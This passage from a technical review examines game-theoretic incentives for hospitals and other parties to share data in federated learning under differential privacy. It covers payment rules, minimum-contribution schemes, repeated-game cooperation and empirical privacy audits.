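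| Rises with k (α = 1) | Does not fall | Does not fall | Does not fall |

More generally, a planner can make the error vanish as the population grows whenever α is below 1/2, but if participants choose their own noise, the error vanishes only when α is below −1/2. The price of stability for the total loss grows as N^(2/3) for α up to −1/2 and as N^((1−2α)/3) for α between −1/2 and 1/2. It stays bounded for larger α.

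If everyone uses the same well-chosen ε, the price of stability is bounded for every α. For α below 1/2, the bound in large groups is (c_max/c_min)^(2/3), where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest privacy costs. If the most sensitive person's privacy cost is a thousand times that of the least sensitive, this guarantees only that the total loss is less than 100 times the optimum. The bound applies only to the best equilibrium, which people may not reach. At ε = 0.34, for example, a person benefits from joining only if at least 18 others join.

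### Better records and more of them

Huang and colleagues add differences in data quality, which they measure by the share of wrong labels. In their game, companies divide the profit from a shared model. In equilibrium, a company contributes at least as much when it holds more records, and no more when its privacy cost or its share of wrong labels rises. The result about labels assumes that wrong labels reduce both the model's accuracy and the company's share of the profit, as well as how much each further record adds to either.

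The researchers tested the game with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They divided 50,000 training photographs at random among five simulated companies and mislabeled up to half of the photographs. With half the labels wrong, accuracy began to fall after 15 rounds of training because the network was fitting the errors. Testing every combination of contributions would have required 10^20 training runs, so the researchers fitted a formula to the measured accuracy and used it to predict what the companies would contribute at equilibrium.

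Researchers compared an equal split of the profit with three rules that reward contributions. To see how the rules differ, suppose a model is worth 6 with hospital A's data alone, 4 with hospital B's alone and 7 with both.

- The *proportional* rule pays according to the number of correctly labelled records. If A supplied 600 of 1,000, it gets 60% of the profit.
- *Leave-one-out* pays according to how much value the model would lose without each contributor. That is 3 for A and 1 for B, so A gets 75%.
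- The *Shapley value* averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. A adds 6 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, an average of 4.5. B's average is 2.5, so A gets 64%.

With an equal split, the companies' contributions were the same at every level of data quality and privacy cost tested. Under the other three rules, companies with cleaner labels contributed more. Leave-one-out generally attracted the most data in total and so produced the most accurate model, but fewer companies contributed. When all five had equally good data, only two contributed, because once two companies have supplied a lot, another adds little accuracy and so earns little. The companies were identical, so any two could have been the contributors.

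Companies can also cheat by copying their own records, which the proportional rule rewards because the server can't see the records. Huang and colleagues suggest that leave-one-out and the Shapley value would discourage this because copies add little accuracy, but they did not test the idea.

### When the number of records is not enough

The five companies all drew their photographs from one collection, so correctly labelled photographs from one company were as useful as those from another. Procaccia and colleagues studied a case where the source matters, using handwriting samples from two people. They trained a character-recognition model on a fixed number of samples, varied the share from each writer, and repeated the test 100 times. The model's error on the first writer's characters fell steadily as that writer's share rose. They found the same pattern when predicting the next letter in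 the lines of Hamlet and Iago.

The total number of records, M, doesn't determine accuracy here. For example, suppose a rare condition appears in 10% of hospital A's scans and 1% of hospital B's, and the model needs at least one example to recognise it. If the hospitals supply m_A and m_B randomly chosen scans, the chance that the pool contains no example is 0.9^(m_A) · 0.99^(m_B).

| Scans from A | Scans from B | Chance of no example |
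|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 100 | 37% |

For this condition, one scan from A is worth about ten from B, but the reverse may be true for a condition that is more common at B. This makes it hard even for a planner to decide who should supply what. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, in general, no efficient method can check whether a given number of records is enough, unless a whole class of problems thought to be hard can also be solved efficiently. On the handwriting data, their approximate method prescribed between 1.7 and 4.2 times as many records as necessary.

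### Why similar parties join together

A partner's data can make the shared model worse for some members. In the game of Yi and colleagues, this happens to members whose mean is far from the group's average. Yi and colleagues write that parties with similar "data quality" join together, but they use "quality" to mean where a party's mean lies, not how accurate its labels are.

If two parties join, every party whose mean lies between theirs will also want to join, because it is at least as close to the group's average as one of those two. The group therefore always consists of parties with neighbouring means. Let L be a party's loss from training alone, and let neighbouring means be Δ apart. The outermost member of a group of k has a loss of L/k + (k − 1)Δ/2, so it stays as long as k is at most 2L/Δ. In the earlier example with 25 parties, L = 7.9 and Δ = 1, so the stable group has 15 members.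 If every party had twice as many records, L would halve and the group would shrink to seven, because parties with more data of their own have less reason to accept a model that suits them poorly.

An outsider wants to join whenever its mean is within L of the group's average, however large the group is. A small group has less data, but the newcomer pulls the group's average further towards its own mean, and the two effects cancel. The server can therefore help parties find a stable group by announcing only the number of members and their average after each round. Yi and colleagues prove that if at least one party starts in the group, this process reaches a stable group or comes very close. Sometimes the two outermost parties keep leaving and rejoining.

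The ten parties left out could train a second model together, but this game allows only one. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) studies participants who form several groups, each with its own model. It does not assume that merging groups always improves the model, or that everyone prefers a larger group whenever merging raises the total benefit. In the 25-party example, five groups of five neighbours would have a total loss of 69.5, compared with 142.9 for one shared model, and no party would gain by switching groups or training alone.

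### A sensitive hospital with many records and a relaxed one with few

Suppose Hospital A has 2,000 records and a privacy cost of 0.00005 per record, while Hospital B has 200 records and a privacy cost of 0.00001 per record. Both have w = 1, can train alone without revealing anything, and follow the earlier learning curve with a = 0.95 and k = 10. If they pool all their records, the outcome is as follows.

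| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy together | Privacy cost | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.809 | 0.815 | 0.100 | −0.093 |
| Hospital B | 0.503 | 0.815 | 0.002 | +0.310 |

B wants to join and A doesn't, although their combined payoff would rise by 0.217. Even if A were no more sensitive about each record than B, it would lose 0.020 in privacy and gain less than 0.007 in accuracy. Pejó and colleagues also found in their recommender experiment that the party with less data gained more.

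A might agree to a smaller exchange. Suppose A gives B 100 records in return for all 200 of B's, and each hospital trains its own model on all the records it then has. A gains about 0.002 and B gains 0.080, much less in total than from full sharing. Full sharing becomes possible if B gives A a payment worth between 0.093 and 0.310. If the hospitals' patients differ so much that each record is worth only a quarter as much to the other hospital, that range narrows to 0.098 to 0.206.

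### Is it fair to pay people for what their data add?

Any payment in this range leaves both hospitals better off, so they still have to agree on an amount. *The Fair Value of Data Under Heterogeneous Privacy Constraints in Federated Learning* (Kang, Pedarsani and Ramchandran, 2023) proposes using the Shapley value, with each contributor's data valued at the privacy level they choose. Contributors who choose more privacy usually add less, so they receive less.

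Three requirements justify paying contributors according to the Shapley value. Contributors who add the same value must get the same pay, and those who add nothing must get nothing. The payments must add up to a set share of the total value. If the data serve two tasks, the pay for both must equal the sum of the pay for each. Once the share to pay out is set, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three.

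Neither hospital can produce the total accuracy gain of 0.319 without the other, so the Shapley value assigns half to each. B would pay A 0.153, and after privacy costs A would be 0.059 better off than alone and B 0.157 better off. But this split depends only on how much the data improve accuracy, not on the privacy cost of revealing them. If A's privacy cost per record were twice as high, its total cost would be 0.2, more than its share of 0.16. A would then refuse, although the hospitals could still make a net gain of 0.117 together.

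Paying contributors more if they value their privacy more would solve this problem, but it would also encourage them to exaggerate how much they value it. Procaccia and colleagues propose reimbursing each party's costs, which removes any reason to misreport what its data are like. However, their rule assumes the organiser already knows the cost per record, and it may need outside money.

The fair price of privacy also depends on how alike people are. Kang and colleagues calculated payments for ten simulated users of an advertising platform that estimates a separate quantity for each user. Five users let the platform see only their combined average, four handed over their own estimates, and one shared nothing. When users differed greatly, those who handed over their own estimates earned the most, because an average reveals little about any one person. When users were similar, payments depended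 more on the amount of data and less on the privacy level.

Fairness between users doesn't limit what the platform keeps. In another example, an estimate is worth 2/3 with one user's data and 1 with both users' data. If each user has a privacy cost of 0.1, the platform does best by paying each user 0.1 and keeping 0.8. This satisfies all three requirements, but the users gain nothing after their privacy costs. Kang and colleagues also consider a stricter version of fairness that treats the platform as another contributor, which would give each user 2/9 and the platform 5/9.

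Both versions require value that people can divide and transfer like money, which is harder when the reward is access to a service. The calculation also assumes that the platform knows everyone's privacy costs. Kang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that the choice of fairness requirements is subjective.

A platform that follows the rule may also collect unrepresentative data. In the two-user example, if the privacy costs differ even slightly and both lie between 1/3 and 2/3, the platform does best by paying just enough to attract the less sensitive user. If people with a disease care most about keeping it private, the platform may collect data mainly from people without it, unless the patients' records are valuable enough for the platform to pay them much more.

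## Which rules raise contributions without money?

Payments can compensate people for lost privacy, but somebody has to fund them. Chessa and colleagues also cite a survey in which only about a quarter of people would accept money for personal information. An organiser can set everyone's noise itself or divide profits according to the value of each party's data. It can also limit what contributors may choose, or make what they receive depend on what they give. These last two kinds of rule can differ in whether they get a group started when nobody contributes, and in whether they leave contributors better off for revealing more.

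### A minimum precision

In the precision game, Chessa and colleagues let the analyst refuse any report below a minimum precision η. People can choose to stay out and still use the published estimate.

People accept a minimum precision above the level they prefer because reporting at their preferred level leaves them better off than staying out. With N = 100, s = 2 and c = w = 1, each person chooses a precision of 0.037. The last bit of that precision adds as much privacy harm as it removes in harm from inaccuracy, but the earlier bits add less privacy harm. Compared with staying out, the whole report reduces the harm from inaccuracy by 0.0027 and adds only 0.0014 in privacy harm. The analyst can raise the minimum until these two amounts are equal.

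Suppose everyone reports with precision η. A person who takes part has a loss of c·η^s + w/(Nη), and a person who drops out has a loss of w/((N − 1)η). Taking part is at least as good when

c·η^(s+1) ≤ w/(N(N − 1)),

so the highest minimum that keeps everyone in is

η* = (w/(c·N(N − 1)))^(1/(s+1)).

For the hundred people, η* is about 0.047. The variance of the estimate falls by 21%, from 0.271 to 0.215. Each person's total loss falls from 0.273 to 0.217, about 30% of the way to the joint optimum of 0.088. Everyone is better off because each person gives up a little privacy and gets more precise reports from the other 99.

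If the analyst sets the minimum higher than η*, people leave until it is worthwhile for the rest to stay.

| Minimum precision | People who report | Variance | Loss if reporting | Loss if staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (they choose 0.037) | 100 | 0.271 | 0.273 | – |
| 0.047 | 100 | 0.215 | 0.217 | – |
| 0.050 | 89 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.225 |
| 0.074 | 50 | 0.271 | 0.277 | 0.271 |
| 0.171 | 14 | 0.418 | 0.447 | 0.418 |

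Any minimum precision between 0.037, the level people choose freely, and 0.074, twice that level, improves the estimate, so the analyst doesn't need to know exactly how much people value their privacy. At 0.074, half the people leave and the estimate is no better than with no rule. At 0.171, the jointly best precision, so many leave that everyone is worse off than with no rule.

In a large group, the best minimum contribution divides the variance by s^(1/(s+1)), whatever c and w are. This factor is 1.26 for s = 2 and never exceeds 1.32, so the rule reduces the variance by at most about 24%. For a linear privacy cost the factor is 1, so the rule doesn't reduce the variance at all.

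When people differ, Chessa and colleagues prove that some minimum still improves the estimate without making anyone leave, but the improvement can be tiny. If one of the hundred people has c = 100, that person would accept a minimum of at most 0.0007, which has no effect on the other 99. If the analyst sets the minimum at 0.047 instead, that person leaves and the variance falls from 0.272 to 0.215. Even the person who leaves is better off, because they can still use the estimate. The risk is that people who leave may differ from the rest in what the analyst wants to measure.

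Chessa and colleagues also consider a study that first recruits people, tells them who has joined, and then asks for their reports. Without a minimum precision, this makes staying out more attractive. If one of the hundred refuses, the other 99 report more precisely, so the variance rises by only 0.0009 instead of 0.0027. This increase is smaller than the privacy cost of 0.0014, so the person refuses. A minimum between 0.0371 and η* prevents this because it already makes the others report more precisely than they would like, so they don't respond to a refusal.

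A minimum precision cannot get a group out of a zero-contribution equilibrium. It only removes options, so someone who gained nothing by being the only one to report still gains nothing. It can also create one. In the earlier case of an analyst who adds new reports to an older study, somebody always gained by reporting at some low precision. If the older study has a variance of 0.01, any minimum above about 0.0001 rules out the reports that were worth making, and nobody reports.

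### Shutting out those who give too little

The minimum has to stay low because people who refuse still get the estimate. If the analyst could withhold it from them, the minimum could be 0.171. Each person who reported would lose 0.088, so anyone who would lose more than that without an estimate would take part, and the best joint outcome would be an equilibrium.

Organisers can withhold a diagnostic model more easily than a published average or a medical discovery. The ten hospitals in the earlier example cannot train a model without the pool. With a = 0.95, k = 10, w = 1 and c = 0.0001, they supply 1,000 records in total if everyone gets the model. If only hospitals that supply at least 464 records get it, each has a payoff of 0.81 when all supply 464, and zero if it stays out. The total then rises to roughly 4,642, the number that maximises their combined payoff.

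Requiring participants to contribute all their data to get the joint model also works for hospitals that can train alone, if there are enough of them. Suppose each hospital holds 1,000 records. With ten hospitals, joining gives each a payoff of 0.79, compared with 0.75 from training alone, which involves no loss of privacy. With four, the payoffs are equal, and with fewer, training alone gives a higher payoff.

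The organiser needs to count genuine records and be willing to turn hospitals away. A minimum of 464 records excludes a hospital with 86 patients, even though that hospital might gain the most from the model.

### Better models for larger contributions

Karimireddy and colleagues replace the single cut-off with a schedule. For each contributor, the server first works out m*, the number of records the contributor would supply if it were on its own. The accuracy it receives then depends on the number m it actually supplies:

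- Up to m*, it gets a model no better than its own records could produce.
- Beyond m*, each further record raises the accuracy it receives by slightly more than c/w, so that supplying the record is just worthwhile.
- Once this accuracy reaches that of the full pool, at m_max records, it gets the full model.

The server can produce the weaker models by training on part of the data or by adding noise to the full model. In equilibrium every contributor supplies m_max. The paper proves that no other rule collects more data among those that leave nobody worse off than training alone and give nobody a better model than the pooled data allows. This rule leaves contributors exactly as well off as training alone, so they would leave if a rule took any more.

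For the ten hospitals, m* is 1,000 and m_max is about 2,608.

| Rule | Records per hospital | Total records | Accuracy | Payoff per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the full model | 100 | 1,000 | 0.750 | 0.740 |
| Access requires 464 records | 464 | 4,642 | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| Accuracy tied to contribution | 2,608 | 26,080 | 0.911 | 0.650 |

The schedule produces by far the best model and the worst payoffs. The hospitals would be better off free-riding on one another. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that contributors keep none of the gain from working together, and say that it goes to the people who use the model. That may serve the public well when contributing means driving a test car for an hour, but it is harder to defend when patients lose privacy, because the rule leads hospitals to reveal more than five times as much as would be best for them jointly.

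The rule fails completely if the hospitals can train alone without losing privacy, a case the paper's guarantee does not cover. A hospital with 2,608 records reaches an accuracy of 0.826 by itself, so it would not join for a payoff of 0.650.

One objection is that the server deliberately hands out worse models when it could just as easily give everyone the best one. According to the paper, this is only a threat, because in equilibrium everyone supplies m_max and gets the full model. That holds for contributors that can always produce more data, but a hospital with only 500 records can't reach m_max, so it gets an accuracy of 0.667 while its partners get about 0.91. Its patients then receive worse diagnoses even if the hospital shares every record it has.

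The server must also know each contributor's cost, because the schedule gives contributors with higher costs the full model for fewer records. If one of the ten hospitals convinced the server that its c was 0.0002, it would get the full model for about 1,690 records and raise its payoff from 0.65 to 0.74.

When the privacy cost is too high for any hospital to act alone, the schedule creates an equilibrium with contributions but does not remove the zero-contribution equilibrium. With c = 0.004, ten hospitals would supply about 202 records each and reach an accuracy of 0.81, but each would also bear a privacy cost of 0.81, leaving no net benefit. This equilibrium survives small differences in cost, unlike the earlier one with 85 records in total. No rule that only withholds or weakens the model can remove the zero-contribution equilibrium here, because a lone contributor can never get a better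 model than its own records would produce, and that model isn't worth the privacy cost.

### Tokens for adding less noise

In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025) make a client's access to the updated model depend on how much noise it adds. Each client adds noise to its updates before sending them, and the server awards it tokens according to its ε, with more tokens for less noise. The client needs these tokens to buy the updated model.

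The server chooses a target, ε_a, and sets the number of tokens needed to get the model so that a client using exactly ε_a earns enough in n rounds. Tokens expire after n rounds, and clients may not train from a model older than that. A client with a smaller ε can't earn enough tokens for the new model before its old one becomes invalid, so it drops out. A client with a larger ε loses more privacy and gets nothing extra. Every client that takes part therefore chooses ε_a, and this is an equilibrium.

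The best value of n is 1, because each round improves the model less than the one before. Tokens then expire before anyone can save them, so the scheme amounts to setting a minimum ε and excluding clients who fall below it. A client continues as long as it values the next round's improvement at least as much as the privacy it gives up. The server can enforce its target without knowing how much each client values privacy, but it learns that the target is too high only when clients leave.

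The researchers tested the scheme by training a small network on handwritten digits. With three clients, all left after round 10 at ε = 25 and after round 42 at ε = 17, but they stayed for the whole run at ε = 15. With ten clients at ε = 20, training collapsed at round 28. It did not collapse when two groups of five took turns, because each client then got two rounds of improvement for one round's loss of privacy.

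These results are weak evidence of how real clients would behave. The researchers fixed every client's ε in advance and invented the formulas for the model's value and the harm from losing privacy, which determined when clients left. The formula for the model's value depends only on the round number, so halving the number of clients per round does not lower it. The privacy protection is also extremely weak. At ε = 15, even in a single round, one input can make an output about 3.3 million times as likely as another input would.

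If the server sets the target as high as clients will tolerate, they gain almost nothing, as under the schedule of Karimireddy and colleagues. A lower target can leave every client better off. The analysis assumes that the model improves every round, which requires others to take part. Tokens for buying the model are worthless if nobody else is improving it, so they don't end a deadlock.

### When nobody can check the noise

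A client could claim a larger ε than it used and still collect the tokens. Pagoti and colleagues consider this unlikely, since no money is at stake and the extra noise would make the shared model worse. But their analysis assumes that the model's value doesn't change when one client adds less noise. If so, one client adding more noise would presumably do little harm either, and the client would gain by lying.

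The server can't tell from a single number whether a participant has added more noise than promised. Someone who promises a precision of 0.047 should send a value with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Secretly doubling the variance raises the standard deviation to about 6.6, but a value 5 away from the average is unremarkable in either case. If an update contains 5,000 independent numbers, the server can estimate their variance to within about 2%. But it must then separate added noise from real differences in the data, and a hospital with unusual patients may look as if it were cheating.

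The analyst could instead penalise reports that land far from the others. Suppose the analyst adds noise to each person's copy of the estimate, with a variance equal to 0.3% of the squared distance between that person's report and the average of everyone else's reports. People who don't report get no copy. A noisier report would then mean a worse copy, so each of the hundred people in the precision game would raise their precision from 0.037 to 0.116. Their total loss, including the harm from the noise added to their copies, would fall from 0.273 to 0.126. Under this rule the analyst would have to penalise everybody, because honest reports also miss the average.

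However, this penalty rewards people for making up a typical value. Someone who roughly knows the average could report a guess and reveal nothing about themselves. If the guess was within one standard deviation of the true average, their loss would be at most about 0.089, compared with 0.126 for an honest reporter. If everyone did this, the estimate would reflect only their guesses.

It is safer if contributors don't add the noise themselves. Chessa and colleagues mainly consider data already held in a secure database, where people only authorise access, so the database could add the noise each person has chosen. Contributors who hold their own data could run the training program on protected hardware that proves which program ran. Such hardware doesn't prove that the records were genuine, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that their rule would also need a way to detect fake data.

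### The threat of ending cooperation

Hospitals continually admit new patients, so they may want to retrain a shared model every few weeks. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, use this repetition to discourage free-riding. All participants agree to contribute more than they would in a single round. If any participant breaks the agreement, they all return permanently to their single-round choices.

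Let δ be the weight that a contributor places on the next round relative to the current one. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile when

δ ≥ (payoff from cheating once − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from cheating once − payoff after the breakdown).

If the ten hospitals with c = 0.0001 agree to supply 464 new records each per round, the jointly best amount, each gets 0.811 per round while all cooperate. A hospital that withholds its records gets 0.852 in that round, but only 0.740 per round after cooperation breaks down. Cooperation is therefore stable if δ is at least 0.37. If the others could exclude the cheater completely, a δ of 0.05 would be enough.

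This threat can also sustain contributions in games where nobody would contribute in a single round. In the earlier example of ten parties estimating an average, each gained 0.4 if all shared, 0.6 by withholding while the others shared, and nothing if all withheld. If they estimate a new average every month, sharing is stable once δ reaches one third, and everyone is better off than if nobody shared. But never sharing is also stable, so the threat can sustain sharing but can't ensure that it starts.

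Zhang and colleagues study clients who weight accuracy differently and bear a computation cost proportional to the number of records they contribute, which has the same effect as a linear privacy cost. In a single round, the clients who care most about accuracy contribute all their data, at most one contributes part of its data, and the rest free-ride. A free-rider that added a record alone would gain too little to cover the cost. But if 50 free-riders each add one record, each gets the benefit of 50 records for the cost of one, so a free-rider can gain even if its ratio of accuracy weight to cost (w/c) is only slightly above one fiftieth of the level at which it would contribute alone.

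Across a range of simulated settings, the best agreement of this kind reduced the number of free-riders by up to 99.3% and increased the amount of training data by up to 82.3%. The increase in data is a better measure of what the agreement achieves, because a client that goes from contributing nothing to contributing a few records no longer counts as a free-rider.

The agreement requires everyone to see who contributed what, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the server can verify this. It also requires new data every round, because a hospital can't withhold records it has already revealed, and its partners can't take back the model they gave it. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can be punished later for cheating in that round, which can undermine cooperation in earlier rounds too.

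Yi and colleagues use a similar threat in their game of joint and local training. If anyone deviates, nobody trains jointly again. But the groups they start from are already stable in a single round, so the threat doesn't increase contributions. It also requires the parties to know one another's data and agree on which of several possible groups to form, so Yi and colleagues prefer the simpler process described earlier.

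### Adjusting contributions during training

The most recent of these methods helps contributors find an equilibrium while the model is still training. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026) have each client slightly adjust its number of records after every round, in whichever direction improves its own payoff. They prove that, under conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per round. In tests on two standard sets of small images, contributions settled and the shared model remained competitive.

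If there are many equilibria, the method adds a small push towards the one that is best by some agreed measure, then gradually removes the push. If the ten hospitals have equal costs, any division of their 1,000 records is an equilibrium, including one where a single hospital supplies nearly all of them. If the agreed measure is the sum of the squared contributions, which is lowest when all are equal, the method leads to 100 records each. Unlike earlier methods, it steers contributors to a better equilibrium without payments. It divides the burden more fairly but doesn't raise the total above 1,000 records.

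The approach of Maleki and colleagues can't help with a deadlock in which no one contributes, because it assumes that every client supplies at least one record. Their conditions also imply that any mixture of two equilibria is an equilibrium. This isn't true for the hospitals with c = 0.004, where totals of 0 and 85 are both stable but a total of 40 is not.

Counting the records a client uses per round is also not enough to account for privacy, because each client draws a new random sample every round. After 50 rounds, a hospital that uses 100 of its 1,000 records per round will have used more than 99% of its records at least once.

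### Getting the first contribution

In the process that Yi and colleagues propose, one volunteer can end a deadlock. When the 25 parties' means are one unit apart and there is no privacy cost, a group that starts with only the middle party gains its 14 nearest neighbours in the next round and is then stable. With a privacy cost, the volunteer is worse off until the others join, unless the organiser supplies the first data itself.

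Conditional pledges would avoid that loss. Suppose each of the ten hospitals with c = 0.004 promises 40 records, and the organiser collects nothing unless all ten promise. A hospital that pledges can't end up contributing alone, so pledging never leaves it worse off than refusing. If the other nine have pledged, its own pledge raises its payoff from zero to about 0.47, its payoff in the best joint outcome. It also can't free-ride, because the organiser collects nothing without its pledge. Nobody pledging is still technically an equilibrium, but the hospitals can leave it without having to trust one another.

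A rule that the project goes ahead only if everyone pledges suits ten hospitals better than ten thousand patients, since one refusal blocks everybody. If nine pledges were enough and all ten hospitals still got the model, each would hope the other nine would pledge so that it didn't have to. The organiser must also be willing to let the project fail when a pledge is missing, and participants may doubt this if the organiser badly wants the model.

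## How well do the models fit real data and real participants?

Applying these games to real contributors requires knowing how much accuracy a contribution adds, how much privacy the contributor loses, and how heavily each contributor weighs one against the other. The experiments described so far mainly tested the first. Researchers trained real models for the film-rating parties, the five companies with photographs and the mean-field clients, but used a program to work out what each contributor would choose. These experiments show what a rational contributor would do given a particular accuracy curve, but not whether hospitals or patients behave that way.

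### Estimating the gain without pooling the data

Two parties that haven't pooled their data must estimate how much they would gain by training together. Cryptographic methods could calculate the gain exactly without revealing the records, but Pejó and colleagues considered them too complex to be practical. They suggested that each party split its own data in two, in proportion to the sizes of the real datasets, and use the two pieces to stand in for those datasets. The party then trains on each piece alone and on both together at several levels of privacy protection, and uses the measured gains to solve the game.

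In a test of this method on Netflix ratings, c/w was 0.1 for both parties. Each party predicted from its own estimate that both would share without noise. With the real joint data, the equilibrium was for both to add noise at ε = 4. The estimated payoffs were much closer to the real ones. The parties expected 0.18 and 0.07 from sharing without noise and would have received 0.21 and 0.07. In the true equilibrium they would have received only 0.14 and 0.06, so both would have done better by sharing without noise, as they had predicted.

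The method can estimate payoffs almost correctly and still predict the wrong equilibrium, because the equilibrium depends on small differences between payoffs. Adding noise at ε = 4 reduces a party's privacy loss by 20%, which is worth 0.02 when c is 0.1. For one of the parties, the same noise also lowers the true benefit by 0.02, from 0.17 to 0.15. At the reported precision, adding noise and not adding it are tied for this party, so even a slight error can change the prediction.

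The printed estimates of one party's benefit typically miss the true values by about 0.1, which is more than half of that party's gain of 0.17. Most of this error comes from levels of protection too heavy for either party to choose. The paper gives a typical error of about 0.001, which agrees with 0.1 only if the printed benefits are percentages. This also supports reading the earlier benefit of 0.990 as a gain of about 1%.

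Splitting the data also overstates the benefit of collaboration, because small datasets gain more from being combined. If a hospital on the earlier learning curve splits its 1,000 records in half, each half reaches an accuracy of 0.667 and both together reach 0.750, a gain of 0.083. A real partner with 1,000 records would raise the hospital's accuracy from 0.750 to 0.809, a gain of 0.059. If the hospital's privacy cost were 0.07, it would join based on the first estimate, but the real gain would not cover that cost.

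A hospital could correct for dataset size by extrapolating its own accuracy curve, but it can't learn from its own records whether the partner's patients are different or the partner's labels are wrong. Pejó and colleagues assume that the two datasets are similar and present the method as a direction for research rather than a sound solution.

### Guaranteed and measured privacy loss

The ε in a differential privacy guarantee is an upper limit that holds against any attacker. To find out what a particular attacker learns, auditors plant recognisable records or updates, called *canaries*, and test how reliably they can tell which ones were used in training. They convert the success rate into a measured ε.

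An early federated audit, *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023), used a word-prediction model and data from 341,000 users of the question site Stack Overflow. The researchers added 1,000 canary clients that sent random updates, and looked for traces of these updates in the final model alone or in the model's changes after every round.

| Guaranteed ε | Measured ε, from every round | Measured ε, from the final model |
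|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

The value of 382 can exceed the guarantee because it is an estimate. Hospitals that train together receive the model in every round, so the middle column applies to a hospital that distrusts its partners. The last column applies to a hospital that worries only about outsiders who see the finished model.

The two columns also imply different shapes for the privacy cost. From the bottom row to the top, one divided by the noise variance, which is comparable to the precision λ, rises 22-fold. The measured loss rises 142-fold for an observer of every round but 3.5-fold for someone who sees only the final model. In the precision game, the exponent s therefore averages about 1.6 for the first observer and 0.4 for the second. The researchers' test on handwritten characters gives about 1.8 and 0.4.

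The precision game assumed an exponent of at least 2, whereas an exponent of 1/2 could leave one person to do all the reporting. The predicted outcome may therefore depend on whom contributors worry about. This comparison is rough, because the server added the noise in these experiments and the contributors did not choose it.

Later audits suggest that the last column is optimistic. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that attacks on DP-SGD, a standard training method, can measure an ε within 30% of the guarantee. Some come close to the guarantee even when the attacker sees only the final model. The audits covered training on one central dataset, so they don't directly contradict the federated result, but they show that a stronger attack can close much of the gap between the measured and guaranteed ε.

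*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) found that attackers who could not see the gradients learned far less than the privacy guarantee allows. The gap was widest at large values of ε, perhaps partly because the auditing method loses precision there.

A low measured ε can mean either that the data are safe or that the attack was weak. Modi and colleagues illustrate this with a version of DP-SGD that filters out unusual records during training. The guarantee stays the same, but the measured ε falls to about zero. They acknowledge that either the filter protects people better than the theory predicts or existing tests miss some leakage.

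Two systems with the same privacy guarantee can leak different amounts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing private synthetic data, notes that different combinations of batch size, learning rate and training length can give the same ε but differ significantly in what attacks recover. A game with a privacy cost of c·ε would treat them all as equally harmful.

### The cost depends on the feared attack

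A contributor who fears that their data could be reconstructed may face a nearly all-or-nothing risk. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) studies linear regression and measures the privacy budget by ρ, a parameter related to ε. Accurate reconstruction is impossible when ρ is far below the information content of a record. When ρ is far above the record's number of dimensions, an attack on one standard method succeeds with high probability. Over most of the range of ρ, a little more noise would hardly change this contributor's risk.

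The measured harm can also level off as ε rises. *SoK* (2026), a study of reconstruction attacks on synthetic tables, compared six ways of generating them with differential privacy. Protection weakened as ε rose to about 10, then hardly changed up to ε = 1,000. If shared training behaves similarly, someone already at ε = 10 loses little more privacy by removing the remaining noise. Their best choice could then jump from strong protection to none as they value accuracy more.

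The amount of data also affects membership inference. *FPLIER* (2026) tested a federated tool for analysing gene activity. Attacks during training were almost perfect when there were few samples relative to the number of variables, and became much less successful as the two numbers got closer. Adding public data therefore helped protect the private samples. This supports the games in which people gain privacy from the size of the pool, although here privacy depends on the size of the data relative to the model.

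Privacy loss also grows during training. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026), membership attacks on a federated model did little better than chance in early rounds and improved steadily afterwards. A smaller ε reduced their success in almost every round. A contributor could therefore limit its exposure by leaving early, but a game in which each participant chooses only once doesn't include that option.

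The type of network can matter as much as the noise. Valadi and colleagues saw little risk from an honest server in modern vision networks. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that a passive observer can recover 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 when the network's first layer connects every input to every unit. It also reports recovering a complete batch of 64 rows of tabular data. A consortium that shares laboratory values should therefore not rely on Valadi and colleagues' reassuring results for images.

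Noise can prevent such attacks, but how much it harms the model varies between experiments. In *Differential Privacy*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025) found that DP-SGD greatly reduced image reconstruction, with a moderate loss of accuracy. A variant with a penalty term in the training objective kept its accuracy but did not stop the attack. In *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied membership inference against clients who protect their own data, and found that the noise needed to stop it significantly damaged the models.

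Strong privacy guarantees may reduce accuracy too much for a medical consortium. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that guarantees below ε = 1 typically reduce complex risk predictions to guesswork. It uses ε ≈ 13.4, at which one record can make an outcome about 660,000 times as likely, and argues that the aim is to stop a server from reconstructing exact records, not to resist an attacker with unlimited computing power. That may be a reasonable engineering choice, but it would be hard to explain to a patient who had been promised differential privacy.

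### What privacy loss do people accept?

The third input, the weight on accuracy relative to privacy, has the least evidence behind it. Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, came closest to measuring it. They asked 311 people, most of them in Britain, to imagine that a non-profit organisation wanted their data. Some considered giving medical records for research on better treatments, and the others a month of chat messages for a free language-learning app.

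Each participant made 225 choices between sharing and refusing. Each time, they saw a statement that misuse could occur in one out of a certain number of cases. The researchers calculated this number from ε and the size of the dataset, n, but showed participants neither. The measure builds on a worst-case formula for an attacker's chance of identifying someone:

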